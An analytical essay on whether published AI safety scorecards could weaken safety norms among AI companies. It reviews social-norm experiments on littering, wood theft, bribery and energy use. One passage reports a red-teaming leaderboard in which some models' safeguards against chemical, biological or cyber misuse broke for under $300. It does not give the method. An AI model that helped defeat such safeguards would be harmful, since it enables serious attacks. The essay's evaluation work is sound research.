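# Does Publicizing Weak AI Safety Practice Lower the Norm? Scorecards, Social Norms and the Evidence on Disclosure

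## Why might exposing poor safety practice make it worse?

A safety comparison is any published scorecard, rating, league table or report that sets AI companies' safety practices side by side. Some grade the company as an organisation, on whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities, whether staff can report problems, and whether it has a safety framework (a published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will then apply). Others test the safeguards a company has put around its models. Not every ranking with "safety" in its name is a safety comparison in this sense. The index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is a property of the product, from which a reader learns little about how the maker handles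 risk.

Publishers of safety comparisons mostly report that practice is poor, and they hope that exposure will push companies to do better. But exposure could also make practice worse, for a reason that social psychologists have debated for decades.

Psychologists use the word "norm" in two senses. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others in their group actually do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others in their group approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated them by studying littering. Hardly anyone approves of littering, so the injunctive norm stays the same while the descriptive norm depends on how much litter is on the floor. The researchers either cleaned a hospital parking garage or scattered litter around it, then put a handbill under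 each driver's windshield wiper and secretly watched what the drivers did with it. In the clean garage, 11 percent dropped it on the ground, compared with 41 percent in the littered one. A 2021 replication also found that the state of the surroundings mattered, according to *Social Norms*, a chapter of an open teaching text from FORRT. The psychologists' explanation is that other people's behaviour is easy evidence about what works, since something everybody does is probably sensible.

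A message can backfire when it conveys both norms and they conflict. Cialdini's *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003) describes how campaigners against drug use, teenage drinking or pollution tend to present the problem as alarmingly frequent. The message "Many people are doing this undesirable thing" condemns the behavior but also tells the audience that it is common.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. The summer edition (2026), released in July, carried the same double message. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. Panelists called the industry's efforts to keep much more capable systems under control "entirely inadequate." An executive at any of the nine can take these results as a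 reprimand, but also as a sign that weak safety practice is normal in the industry.

### The argument and its weak points

Spelled out, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety comparisons reveal that most companies do little.
2. Companies take their rivals' conduct as a guide to their own.
3. The evidence of what is common outweighs the report's disapproval.
4. So publication lowers safety practice.

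Premise 1 looks secure, given the grades. But it supports the argument only if the people who run AI companies learn something from those grades, and whether they then see the norm as higher or lower depends on what they believed before. Tankard and Paluck point out in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016) that people's perceptions of a norm rarely match actual rates of behaviour. A manager who had assumed that competitors were careful will revise downward on seeing a column of Ds and Fs, while one who had assumed that they did nothing will revise upward. Research on climate has found something like the second case. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found that American adults vastly underestimated how common climate-friendly behaviour was, and that correcting the mistake made them more willing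 to act. So a dismal report could in principle raise the perceived norm, if the industry had expected worse. To settle the question, someone would have to ask staff at AI companies what they think their rivals do, before a comparison comes out and again afterwards.

AI companies may already know about each other's weak safety practices, since the institute's reviewers work largely from public documents that competitors can read too. Publishing a grade might still matter. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) build on models in which people follow their own motives but also want to conform, and don't know others' motives. People in these models give public information extra weight because each knows that the others have seen it, which helps them coordinate. If AI companies behave similarly, a published grade could shift the norm among them even if they had each privately guessed the same thing,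 but whether they do is an open question.

Premise 2 applies findings about individuals to companies. The drivers in the garage were individuals deciding what to do with a piece of paper. A decision to delay a product for safety testing goes through executives, lawyers and investors, and "what the company believes" is shorthand for what some of those people believe. Supporting the premise would require documents in which companies tie their safeguards to what competitors do, or cases in which a bad practice spread from one firm to others that had learned of it. There is at least a hint of the first kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own if their systems neared certain danger lines, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors.

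That doesn't show a norm at work, however. Cialdini and colleagues had to address a rival explanation for their results, that people litter more in a dirty place because one more handbill does little extra damage there. An AI company can reason similarly. If everyone else is careless, its own restraint adds little to the world's safety and loses it market share. It would then be responding to its rivals without caring what is normal. This matters for scorecards because such a company already has good reason to watch its competitors. A scorecard may therefore add little to what it knows, and disapproval in the text won't change its calculation.

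Premise 3 is the weakest, at least as a general rule, and the founders of the theory did not hold it. Cialdini and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from the garage experiment that descriptive norms are the stronger kind. In their account, people follow whichever kind of norm has their attention. They first tested this by accident, when wind blew the litter in the garage against a wall, as though someone had swept it there, and almost nobody added to it. They then repeated the experiment with the same amount of litter, either scattered or swept into piles. Among people who had just watched a stranger drop a handbill, 45 percent littered when the litter was scattered and 18 percent when it was in piles. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993), a follow-up, found that drawing attention to disapproval of littering reduced it in both clean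 and dirty surroundings.

A table of grades is more like swept litter than scattered litter, because an F is clearly a judgment rather than a neutral report of what companies do. But an injunctive norm concerns approval within one's own group, and the graders are outside that group. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), which covered the July grades, noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly. A company can dismiss the judges on such grounds and still believe what the table shows about other companies' behaviour. Experiments relevant to premise 3 would therefore hold the facts about common behaviour constant and vary the disapproval,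 including who expresses it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else about publication pushes harder in the opposite direction. The direct test is to compare what companies do before and after somebody grades them, ideally against similar companies that nobody graded. Without that second group, it is easy to mistake the effect of something else for the effect of grading. For example, the retreat from pause pledges, which came to light in the fourth edition of the Index, is what we would expect if exposing poor practice made it worse, but we would also expect it if the race between companies had become fiercer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in the same edition that the capabilities race "has become more extreme."

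### The case for publishing

The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profit over safety, so it wants to counter that incentive with reputational pressure. It also wants to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments.

This kind of pressure depends on naming companies, which makes a scorecard different from the campaigns that worried Cialdini. A poster about the millions who take drugs doesn't single out any of its readers, but the 2026 Index showed xAI dropping from fourth place to seventh and Meta climbing from sixth to fourth. Even if weak practice is common, a company is less able to go unnoticed when the table lists every company. It is harder to tell how much companies mind. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than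 half of them now answer it, after little or no interest at first. He is hardly neutral, and the four companies that did not answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are the bottom four in the table. Shame may mainly affect companies that were already trying. Not answering may also have lowered the four companies' scores, since the reviewers use the survey as evidence.

Exposure can work on a company that feels no shame, provided other people act on what they learn. Business customers can buy elsewhere, engineers with several job offers can take safety into account, and legislators can write rules. Evidence of this would be lost contracts, recruiting trouble and votes, which can be observed without knowing what executives think is normal.

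A comparison may also show lagging companies what they could be doing. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presented tests of four leading models under identical conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, which makes it hard for a company with a broken safeguard to claim that meeting the standard is impossible. The descriptive norm helps here because the comparison highlights what the better companies do. Publishers can choose to emphasise this, and the worry about worsening safety practice applies much less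 when they do.

### Different readers, different effects

Companies are only one audience for the grades. On the day the July grades came out, the public-radio programme Here & Now ran an item titled *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Listeners have no safety budgets to cut, so hearing that the best company earned a C+ doesn't give them an excuse to do less. If anything, it gives them a reason to support regulation.

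Experiments on environmental rules give that some indirect support. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. If news of voluntary effort reduces demand for regulation, a report that the effort is patchy and weak might sustain it. This is an inference, because the experiments did not test the exposure of bad behaviour. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress by early December 2026, each of which would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. How much scorecards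 contributed to these bills, if at all, is unknown.

So one report can weaken a norm among companies and strengthen the demand for rules among legislators. But the two can also move together. When Andre and colleagues corrected people's beliefs about how many others were acting on climate, support for climate policies rose along with willingness to act. News that hardly anyone is trying could therefore reduce both, which would be worse than weakening the norm alone, though this inference would need testing before anyone relied on it.

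People within a company can also use the same result to argue for different things. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade any company received. In a budget meeting, a safety team could cite the C+ to ask for more funding, and a product manager could cite the rank to argue against it. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018) revisits an electricity experiment in which households that learned they used less than their neighbours went on to use more.

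Much of the disagreement about scorecards comes from confusing three outcomes: what companies do, what they think is expected of them, and what the public demands. One can change without the others. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Tankard and Paluck surveyed a sample of 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, respondents thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. Similarly, neither a survey finding that AI executives thought less of their rivals' precautions nor a rise in public support for regulation would establish that any company had changed its safeguards.

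A company may also do what it thinks outsiders expect, but only on paper. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but some of the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A count of frameworks would show progress over that period, even though four of those five companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

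## Does saying that bad behaviour is common encourage it?

Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when a message meant to improve behaviour makes it worse in some or all of the people who receive it. To show that this has happened, researchers need a comparison group that received no message, because a useless message and a harmful one can both look bad next to one that works well. They also learn more by watching what people do than by asking what they would do. The experiments in which people learned that misconduct is widespread vary a lot on both counts, and the most famous one had no group without a message.

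### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to warn that visitors stole 14 tons of petrified wood a year. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such signs make stealing look normal. Over five weekends, they put their own signs at the start of three paths and placed 20 pieces of wood at marked spots along each one. Every two hours they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. The 2,655 visitors who took part didn't know they were in a study.

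Two of the four messages described what earlier visitors had done, which is a descriptive norm. The other two were pleas, which the researchers treated as injunctive norms.

| Main wording of the sign | Picture | Pieces taken | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Three visitors taking wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | One visitor photographing wood | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
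| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Three visitors photographing wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | One visitor stealing, with a red bar across the hand | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

The clearest result is that visitors took nearly five times as large a share of the wood when they read that many people had stolen it (top row) as when they read a plea not to (bottom row). But this could mean only that the plea worked well. The natural way to test whether the report of theft did harm is to compare the two signs about past visitors, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Cialdini and colleagues did find the "many past visitors" sign significantly worse than the other three combined, but those three include the very successful "please don't" sign. Without it, the comparison is 7.92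 percent against 5.17, and a chi-square test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.13.

The researchers also left no path without a sign, so we can't tell whether 7.92 percent is more theft than there would have been without one. Their tests treat each stolen piece of wood as a separate decision, although a family that takes three pieces has probably decided only once. With 19 thefts in one row and 15 in another, a couple of families that each took several pieces could affect the results.

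The researchers tested each message in a positive and a negative form because people pay more attention to negative information. They expected negative wording to strengthen whichever norm the message conveyed, making a plea more effective and a report of theft more damaging. They showed the signs to 72 students, who said that the negative versions focused them more on the norm. In the park, the plea worked significantly better in its negative form. The report of theft did worse in its negative form, as predicted, but this is the same non-significant difference described above.

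None of the experiment's signs both reported that theft was common and condemned it, which is the combination that worries critics of scorecards. The "please don't remove" sign pictured one visitor stealing but didn't suggest that many people do, and the "many past visitors" sign contained no plea. The park's old sign did both, as a safety comparison does, by giving the tonnage stolen and calling the theft vandalism of the visitor's own heritage. The experiment therefore shows that a prohibition deters theft better than a bare report of it, but it doesn't show what happens when a reader gets the report and the condemnation together.

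### How much wood was disappearing?

Cialdini and colleagues accepted the park's figure of 14 tons. They also noted that fewer than 5 percent of visitors take wood when they have the chance, but that even this small share adds up with about a million visitors a year. So their two signs, one saying that "many" past visitors had taken wood and the other that "the vast majority" had left it, were both fair descriptions. They thought the park should not have implied that theft was pervasive, and should have described the thieves as a tiny minority.

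The tonnage figure now looks doubtful. Around 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona's Petrified Forest Is Stealing Away* reported a geologist's estimate of 25,000 pounds a year and a former superintendent's estimate that one visitor in five left with some wood. In another Times story, *Visitors Abscond With National Park's Petrified Wood*, officials admitted that they didn't know exactly how much was leaving but were sure it was a lot. According to CBS News' *On The Trail*, rangers who claimed to be losing a ton a month eventually asked around and realised that nobody knew where the number came from.

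Bill Parker, the park's paleontologist, checked the story against old photographs. He and a colleague found 200 of them, some dating from the 1880s, and took new pictures from the same spots (*Earth Notes Petrified Forest Repeat Photography*, from the Arizona radio station KNAU). *Petrified Forest National Park Rephotography*, by Williams, the park's museum curator, gives the number as 175. The logs and the fields of chips had hardly changed. Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona's Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike* adds that some of the places people remembered as full of wood were in rock layers that wouldn't have held any, and that some "missing" wood may lie under paved walkways.

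The photographs discredit the claim that the park was vanishing, because they would show if visitors had stripped a hillside. They would not show the theft of a few small chips, and Smithsonian magazine still puts the share of visitors caught stealing at one to two percent. If people follow what they believe others do, an exaggerated report of misconduct does harm that an accurate one does not, because readers come to believe in a norm that doesn't exist. The publisher of a safety comparison could make the same mistake by marking a safeguard as absent when the company just hasn't described it publicly.

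The park has since taken down the signs about rampant theft and now thanks visitors for doing the right thing. It has also put away most of its display of apology letters from people who mailed back stolen wood, partly because staff had the impression that some visitors were taking wood so they could return it and see their own letter on the board. Nobody has measured this boomerang effect.

The administrators at first kept the old signs after Cialdini and colleagues reported their results, because visitors had told rangers that hearing about the scale of the theft would make them less likely to steal. People may not be good judges of what influences them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Beliefs about what other people did predicted respondents' behaviour better than any other belief in the survey,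 yet respondents rated other people's behaviour as the least important influence on their decisions. Executives may likewise be wrong about whether a scorecard sways them.

### Prejudice and health

Campaigners against prejudice often stress that everyone stereotypes, hoping people will watch themselves more carefully. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt (2015), in *Condoning stereotyping?*, tested the effect of this message in a series of experiments. People who read that stereotyping is very common expressed more stereotypes than people who read that it is rare. Many people stereotype without meaning to, so it is a less obvious candidate for imitation than theft.

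The researchers also tested a message that everyone tries to overcome their stereotypes. Men who received it treated others more fairly than men who received no information, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the study, which is good evidence that the message helped. This descriptive norm is unusual because it describes what people attempt, so it can be true even if most of them fail. A publisher with bad results to report could use the same approach honestly, provided that the companies really are trying.

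Some health education programmes have had similarly disappointing results. Cialdini and colleagues cite a university programme on eating disorders in which young women described their own harmful habits, and participants had more symptoms afterwards than before. They also cite a New Jersey programme that told teenagers how many adolescents kill themselves, and left participants more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their problems. Both programmes did much more than report how common a behaviour was. Vivid testimony could give people ideas, or make them notice symptoms they already had, without changing their sense of what is normal. Another study measured beliefs directly, and found that junior high school students who practised resisting their classmates' offers of alcohol came to believe that drinking was more common than they had thought. That is the first step of a boomerang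 effect, but it doesn't show that any of them drank more.

### Paying bribes in Lagos

The strongest test comes from Lagos, Nigeria, where Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, recruited a representative sample of residents and had 1,200 of them play a game for real money, on a tablet, in their own homes. Each player heard that a stranger elsewhere in the city was also playing and that each of them had $5. The player could keep the $5, or spend $1.50 of it to bribe a third party and get the stranger's $5 too. A player who bribed would end up with $8.50, about four days' pay at the minimum wage, and the stranger would get nothing.

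The stranger did not exist, but most players behaved as though someone would lose out. Of the 200 players who received no message, 41 percent paid the bribe. The others first received one of five short texts about corruption. The text describing how widespread corruption is raised the probability of bribing by 13 percentage points.

The other four messages were meant to reduce bribery, but none did so overall. Neither the text about corruption as a local problem nor the one about corruption as theft of the taxes people pay made a significant difference. Bribery was somewhat higher with a text about the state government's successes against corruption, but not significantly so. Most surprisingly, a text describing the outcry against corruption from many religious leaders raised bribery by 10 points, though this is significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10.

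Nigeria is a very religious country, so the players had reason to respect the people who were disapproving. In the Petrified Forest, a plea not to steal had worked better than anything else. The results may differ because a plea doesn't imply that the behaviour is common, but an outcry does, since religious leaders are unlikely to protest together about something rare. If so, a publisher can't offset the bad news in a scorecard just by condemning bad practice more strongly.

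Cheeseman and Peiffer then split the players by how common they believed corruption to be. Among the 57 percent who thought it more common, whom they call pessimistic perceivers, the messages about widespread corruption and religious leaders each raised bribery by about 20 percentage points. The messages about government success and taxes each raised it by about 12. Among the other players, no message increased bribery, and the tax message reduced it by 15 points. The groups are small, with little more than a hundred pessimistic perceivers per message, so the individual figures are rough. But the pattern held when the researchers divided the players differently.

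If the messages had worked by informing people, the pessimists should have responded least, since nearly all of them already rated corruption as extremely widespread. Instead they responded, while the people who might have been shocked to hear it did not. The messages also didn't measurably change anybody's beliefs about how common corruption was. They seem to have reminded the pessimists of something they already believed at the moment when they had to choose. This weakens one reassuring argument about AI scorecards, that companies already know how little their rivals do, because the people susceptible to the messages in Lagos were those who already believed corruption was widespread.

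The researchers asked about beliefs only after showing the messages. This is a flaw because the study depends on what people believed beforehand, although the researchers checked that the answers did not differ between groups. The game was also simpler than real bribery, because the player knew the bribe's price and that it would succeed.

### Bribing a police officer in Costa Rica

In real life, people don't know whether an official will accept a bribe. A driver who offers money to an honest police officer may end up in worse trouble than a speeding ticket. A driver who learns that corruption is common therefore has a practical reason to risk a bribe, apart from any wish to behave like other people, because the officer is more likely to accept. This can't explain the Lagos result, where acceptance was guaranteed, but it fits a study in Costa Rica fairly well.

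For *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2016), Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues interviewed 4,200 adults in and around San José, Costa Rica. Some saw a flyer with a bar chart showing that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption had risen from 16 percent in 2006 to 24 percent in 2011. Others saw a flyer about the courts, which had jailed only 47 people in a year with 6,812 cases of assault with a deadly weapon. The rest saw no flyer. Later in the interview, the researchers asked everyone whether they would be willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a ticket.

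People lie about their willingness to bribe, so the researchers asked about it twice. First they showed each person two statements, one about willingness to bribe and one about whether the person's mother was born in the last three months of the year. The person said only whether exactly one of the statements was true, so the interviewer couldn't tell whether that person was willing to bribe. But the researchers knew what share of mothers are born in those months, so they could estimate the share of the whole group that was willing. At the end of the interview, they asked each person directly.

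Combining both sets of answers, they estimated that 35 percent of those who saw the corruption flyer would bribe, against 27 percent of those who saw nothing. The flyer about the courts had no such effect (24 percent), so general bad news about the state was not enough. The comparison is well designed, but the result is fragile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from 1 to 15, and the difference was not significant on either set of answers alone. The estimate also depends on a statistical model that assumes people answer the disguised question honestly and never falsely confess to the open one. And what people said they would do at an imaginary traffic stop is weaker evidence than what the players in Lagos did with real money.

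Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging*, a survey experiment on corruption in the Honduran tax agency, confirms the backfiring that Cheeseman and Peiffer found. Their review of earlier work describes a survey of 1,000 people in Jakarta, where all four messages about corruption, including one meant to mobilise people, lowered confidence that citizens could easily take part in fighting it. But in Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, a message about how widespread corruption is had no significant effect on attitudes to reporting it, and a message about corruption as a local issue made people more favourable to reporting it. These surveys measured attitudes to fighting corruption, and someone who has given up on changing the system may still refuse to pay a bribe.

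### Good news can backfire too

People don't always copy behaviour they are told is common, even when it is good. Aarhus University's *When social norms interventions produce boomerang effects* summarises a supermarket study in which researchers added information about other shoppers' behaviour to signs promoting sustainable seafood in Norway and Germany. They tracked sales before, during and after the campaign. Sales of the labelled products did not increase in Norway, and their share of the seafood sold fell significantly in Germany. The researchers ruled out the possibility that customers had overlooked the signs.

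These were ordinary purchases that people made with their own money, and they moved in the wrong direction. That counts against any simple rule for predicting what a norm message will do. It doesn't support the worry about publicising misconduct, because nobody told the shoppers that most people bought unsustainable fish. A publisher who switches from reporting failures to praising the companies that do well may be choosing the better approach, but can't assume it will work.

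### How strong is the effect, and in whom?

The two bribery studies found similar relative effects. In Lagos, the message that corruption is widespread raised bribery by about a third compared with no message, and in Costa Rica, the flyer raised stated willingness to bribe by slightly less. In the Petrified Forest, theft was more than 50% higher under the "many past visitors" sign than under the positive version, but the base rate was so low that the difference was about three pieces in a hundred, and it may have been chance. The true effects are probably smaller than these figures, because journals and readers prefer surprising results, and an awareness campaign that backfires is a more attractive finding than one that does nothing.

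Of these studies, only the one in Lagos both compared a message about widespread misconduct with no message and let people gain by misbehaving on the spot. It suggests that reminding people that misconduct is common can make them more willing to join in, mainly if they already believed it was. The reminder didn't have this effect on people who thought better of their neighbours, so the study supports a narrower claim than the popular one.

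People who had witnessed corruption were more likely to be pessimists, and staff at AI companies see their industry's shortcuts first-hand, so they may well resemble the pessimists. But the players in Lagos and the drivers in Costa Rica were individuals choosing in private, with no reason to fear that anyone would publish their names next to a grade. The messages also didn't tell people how they compared with the average. Telling them can have a separate effect on those who were doing better than most.

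## Does publishing an average pull the better performers down?

A published average gives people who are doing worse than most a reason to catch up, but people who are doing better may take it as a sign that they can ease off. The best-known evidence for these reactions comes from an experiment on household electricity use in San Marcos, California, which Schultz and colleagues published in 2007.

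### Doorhangers in San Marcos

The local utility refused to share its customers' data, Schultz and colleagues later recalled, so they chose 290 homes with visible meters and read the meters themselves. After two baseline readings, they left a doorhanger at each home giving the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average (a descriptive norm) and tips for saving energy. On a randomly chosen half of the doorhangers, they also drew a face to convey an injunctive norm, happy for households below the average and sad for those above it. They left a second doorhanger a week later and took a final reading three weeks after that.

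| Households | Message | Baseline (kWh a day) | First week (kWh a day) | Change | Change over the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| 63 above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| 79 below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| 81 below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

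The last column leaves out 41 households that were above the average on one doorhanger and below it on the other.

In the first week, heavy users cut back with either message. Light users who saw only the average used significantly more electricity than before. Those who also got a happy face used slightly more, but the increase could have been chance. The researchers think people dislike straying from the norm in either direction, so seeing an average moves both heavy and light users toward it, while approval gives light users a reason to keep their use low.

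This would help explain the mixed record of campaigns against student drinking. Nearly half of the 746 American colleges surveyed in 2002 had tried telling students that their classmates drank less than they thought. But some students underestimate how much others drink (a fifth by one estimate, nearly half by another), and the true figure could encourage them to drink more.

The experiment became one of the most cited in psychology. It inspired Opower, a company that sends households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'.

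### What would have happened without a message?

The light users might have used more electricity anyway. After an unusually high or low measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has acted to change it, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

In a hypothetical group of six households, two normally use 10 kWh a day, two use 15 and two use 20, but in any fortnight each uses 3 more or 3 less than normal because of visitors, holidays and so on. In the first fortnight, one household in each pair is down and the other is up, so their readings are 7, 13, 12, 18, 17 and 23, with an average of 15. The three households below that average used 7, 13 and 12, which averages 10.7. But they normally use 10, 10 and 15, so our best guess for their next average is 11.7. Even if nobody tells the households anything, use in these three will seem to have risen by 1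 kWh a day, and use in the three above the average will seem to have fallen by the same amount.

These invented changes are about as large as the real ones in San Marcos. Regression to the mean also leaves the whole group's average roughly unchanged, as happened with the households that saw only the average. Weighted by the number of households, their rise and fall add up to a net drop of about 0.05 kWh a day. But a norm that pulled equally from both sides would have the same effect, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

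Regression to the mean can easily pass for social influence. In *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, Yu and Chen (2015) asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. They told the students that a computer was displaying other students' average rating, but that they wouldn't see it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. By a standard method of analysis, their ratings had shifted significantly towards the group ratings they had never seen. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the first ratings into account.

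Researchers usually rule out regression to the mean by following a similar group that gets no message, since its members will also drift toward the average. The San Marcos study had no such group, so we can't tell from it whether learning the average raised anyone's electricity use.

We can still compare the two kinds of doorhanger, because households were randomly assigned to one or the other and regression should have affected both groups about equally. Light users' electricity use rose by 0.65 kWh a day more when the doorhanger showed only the average than when it also had a happy face. Schultz and colleagues reported that one rise was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't show that the two rises differ, and they didn't report a test of the difference. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a t-value of about 1.4 for the first week, well within the range of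 chance, and about 2.0 for the later period, which is borderline.

Even if the gap is real, it has two possible explanations. The average may have raised electricity use and the happy face may have cancelled out the increase, which is how the researchers interpreted it. Or the average may have had no effect, and the happy face persuaded people to use less than they otherwise would have. In that case, approval reduces electricity use, but there was no boomerang effect to prevent.

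### Trials with a control group

Verkooijen, Stok and Mollen added the missing control group in *The power of regression to the mean* (2015), though they studied food instead of electricity. In one study they sorted students by how much fruit they ate, and in another by how many unhealthy snacks they ate. A week later, half the students received feedback comparing them with the norm, and the other half received none. The feedback did not change what students ate in either study, compared with the control group.

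So regression alone could produce a pattern like the one in San Marcos. But the feedback didn't improve the diets of the students who were eating badly either, whereas in controlled trials, similar feedback does get heavy users of electricity and water to cut back. Since the feedback had no effect on anyone, we can't learn much from it about the side effects of feedback that works.

A later study by some of the San Marcos researchers is more informative. In *Personalized Normative Feedback and the Moderating Role of Personal Norms*, Schultz, Messina and colleagues randomly assigned 301 households near San Diego to receive different messages about water or no message. Over the following week, households that saw the neighbourhood average used 26 percent less water than households that saw no comparison. Those whose message also included a face used 16 percent less, but the difference between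 the two messages was not statistically significant.

Among households that were mailed the average, heavy users cut back sharply compared with the control group, while light users used slightly more. The faces removed this pattern. The rise among light users could be a boomerang effect even after accounting for regression to the mean, but the researchers describe it only as a trend. The data cover a single week and groups of about 44 households, all volunteers.

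Much larger trials have found no boomerang effect. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed randomised trials of Opower's reports covering 600,000 households across the United States. The average household cut its electricity use by 2.0 percent, and the tenth of households that had used the most cut theirs by 6.3 percent. The tenth that had used the least still used 0.3 percent less than similar households in the control group, whereas a pull towards the average would have made them use more. In a trial by Ferraro and Price (2011) with more than 100,000 households, heavy water users responded most, but light users cut back too.

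Opower's reports also labelled each household's electricity use with a degree of approval, which may have prevented a boomerang effect. Allcott tested this by comparing households just either side of the cutoff between two labels. These households use almost the same amount of electricity, so any sudden difference in their later use is probably due to the label. The labels made no significant difference to whether light users increased their consumption. This weakens the case for approval as a safeguard but doesn't settle it, because Allcott compared different degrees of approval, not approval with no label.

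An Italian energy company got a different result when it emailed similar reports to about 418,000 customers and left out another 46,000 as a control group. Its reports gave each household one, two or three thumbs up. Customers who barely earned a third thumb then used less electricity than those who narrowly missed it, although a second thumb made no difference. The third thumb went to light users, and its approval gave them a reason not to increase their use toward the average.

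The company also added one of two sentences to its reports at random, saying either that more than 80 percent of customers take action to save energy or that more than 80 percent consider saving it important. The third thumb reduced electricity use among customers who read about what others do, but not among those who read about what others value. So approval may work best when readers also learn that most people already do what is being approved. That would be discouraging for the publisher of a typical safety comparison, who has to condemn weak practice while reporting that it is common. But the effects were small, and the programme as a whole cut electricity use by only about 0.35 percent.

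An experiment lasting one or four weeks may catch a reaction that wouldn't last. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) found that households cut their energy use soon after their first reports and then slip back, and that these swings get smaller as the reports keep coming. Longer trials are therefore probably the better guide for a scorecard that comes out twice a year.

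### When the two norms conflict

An energy report tells frugal households that most people use more than they do and that using less is good. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, studied a sharper conflict between what others do and what they approve of. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. The researchers influenced what the deciding players expected others in their position to do and what they thought those others considered right. When the two conflicted, expectations about what others would do predicted how players split the money, while beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect after controlling for those expectations.

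The approval came from other players in the same position. If even that influenced the dictators less than the expectation that others would be selfish, the disapproval of outside graders may have little effect. But in the littering experiments, disapproval worked even in dirty places, possibly because people can drop a handbill without thinking about what others do, so reminding them of the rule can change their behavior. The dictators were already weighing both norms, and the reader of a scorecard seems more likely to do the same.

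A hotel experiment shows that bad news about a norm doesn't always do harm. In *Using normative social influence to promote conservation among hotel guests* (2008), researchers put one of six signs in each bathroom and recorded how many towels guests had replaced during 2,359 stays. One sign said that nearly 25 percent of guests reuse their towels, which implies that most don't. The researchers found no effect from this sign, or from any other that described only what guests do or only what they approve of. Guests used fewer towels when a sign said both that nearly 75 percent reuse them and that many approve of saving energy. A publisher can use that combination only if most companies are behaving well.

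### First place and last place

Most safety comparisons also rank companies, and a rank may affect people differently from an average. *Rank And Response* (Bhanot, 2017) tested this on water customers in Castro Valley, California. The detailed figures are in a working paper covering 5,180 households (Bhanot, 2015).

Bhanot matched each household with four others that had similar gardens and the same number of occupants. Some households received letters showing their rank among the five in neutral terms. Others received a ranking with a ribbon and the slogan "Go for the Win!" A control group received letters without a ranking. Bhanot calculated the rank each control household would have had, then compared households that knew their rank with similar ones that didn't.

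After the first letter, light users who saw the neutral ranking used 12 gallons a day more than light users in the control group. This is the clearest boomerang effect in any of these trials, and regression to the mean can't explain it. But the effect faded, and over the whole experiment of about half a year the difference was less than 4 gallons a day and no longer statistically significant. The competitive version of the ranking prevented the effect, perhaps because it gave light users a rank to defend.

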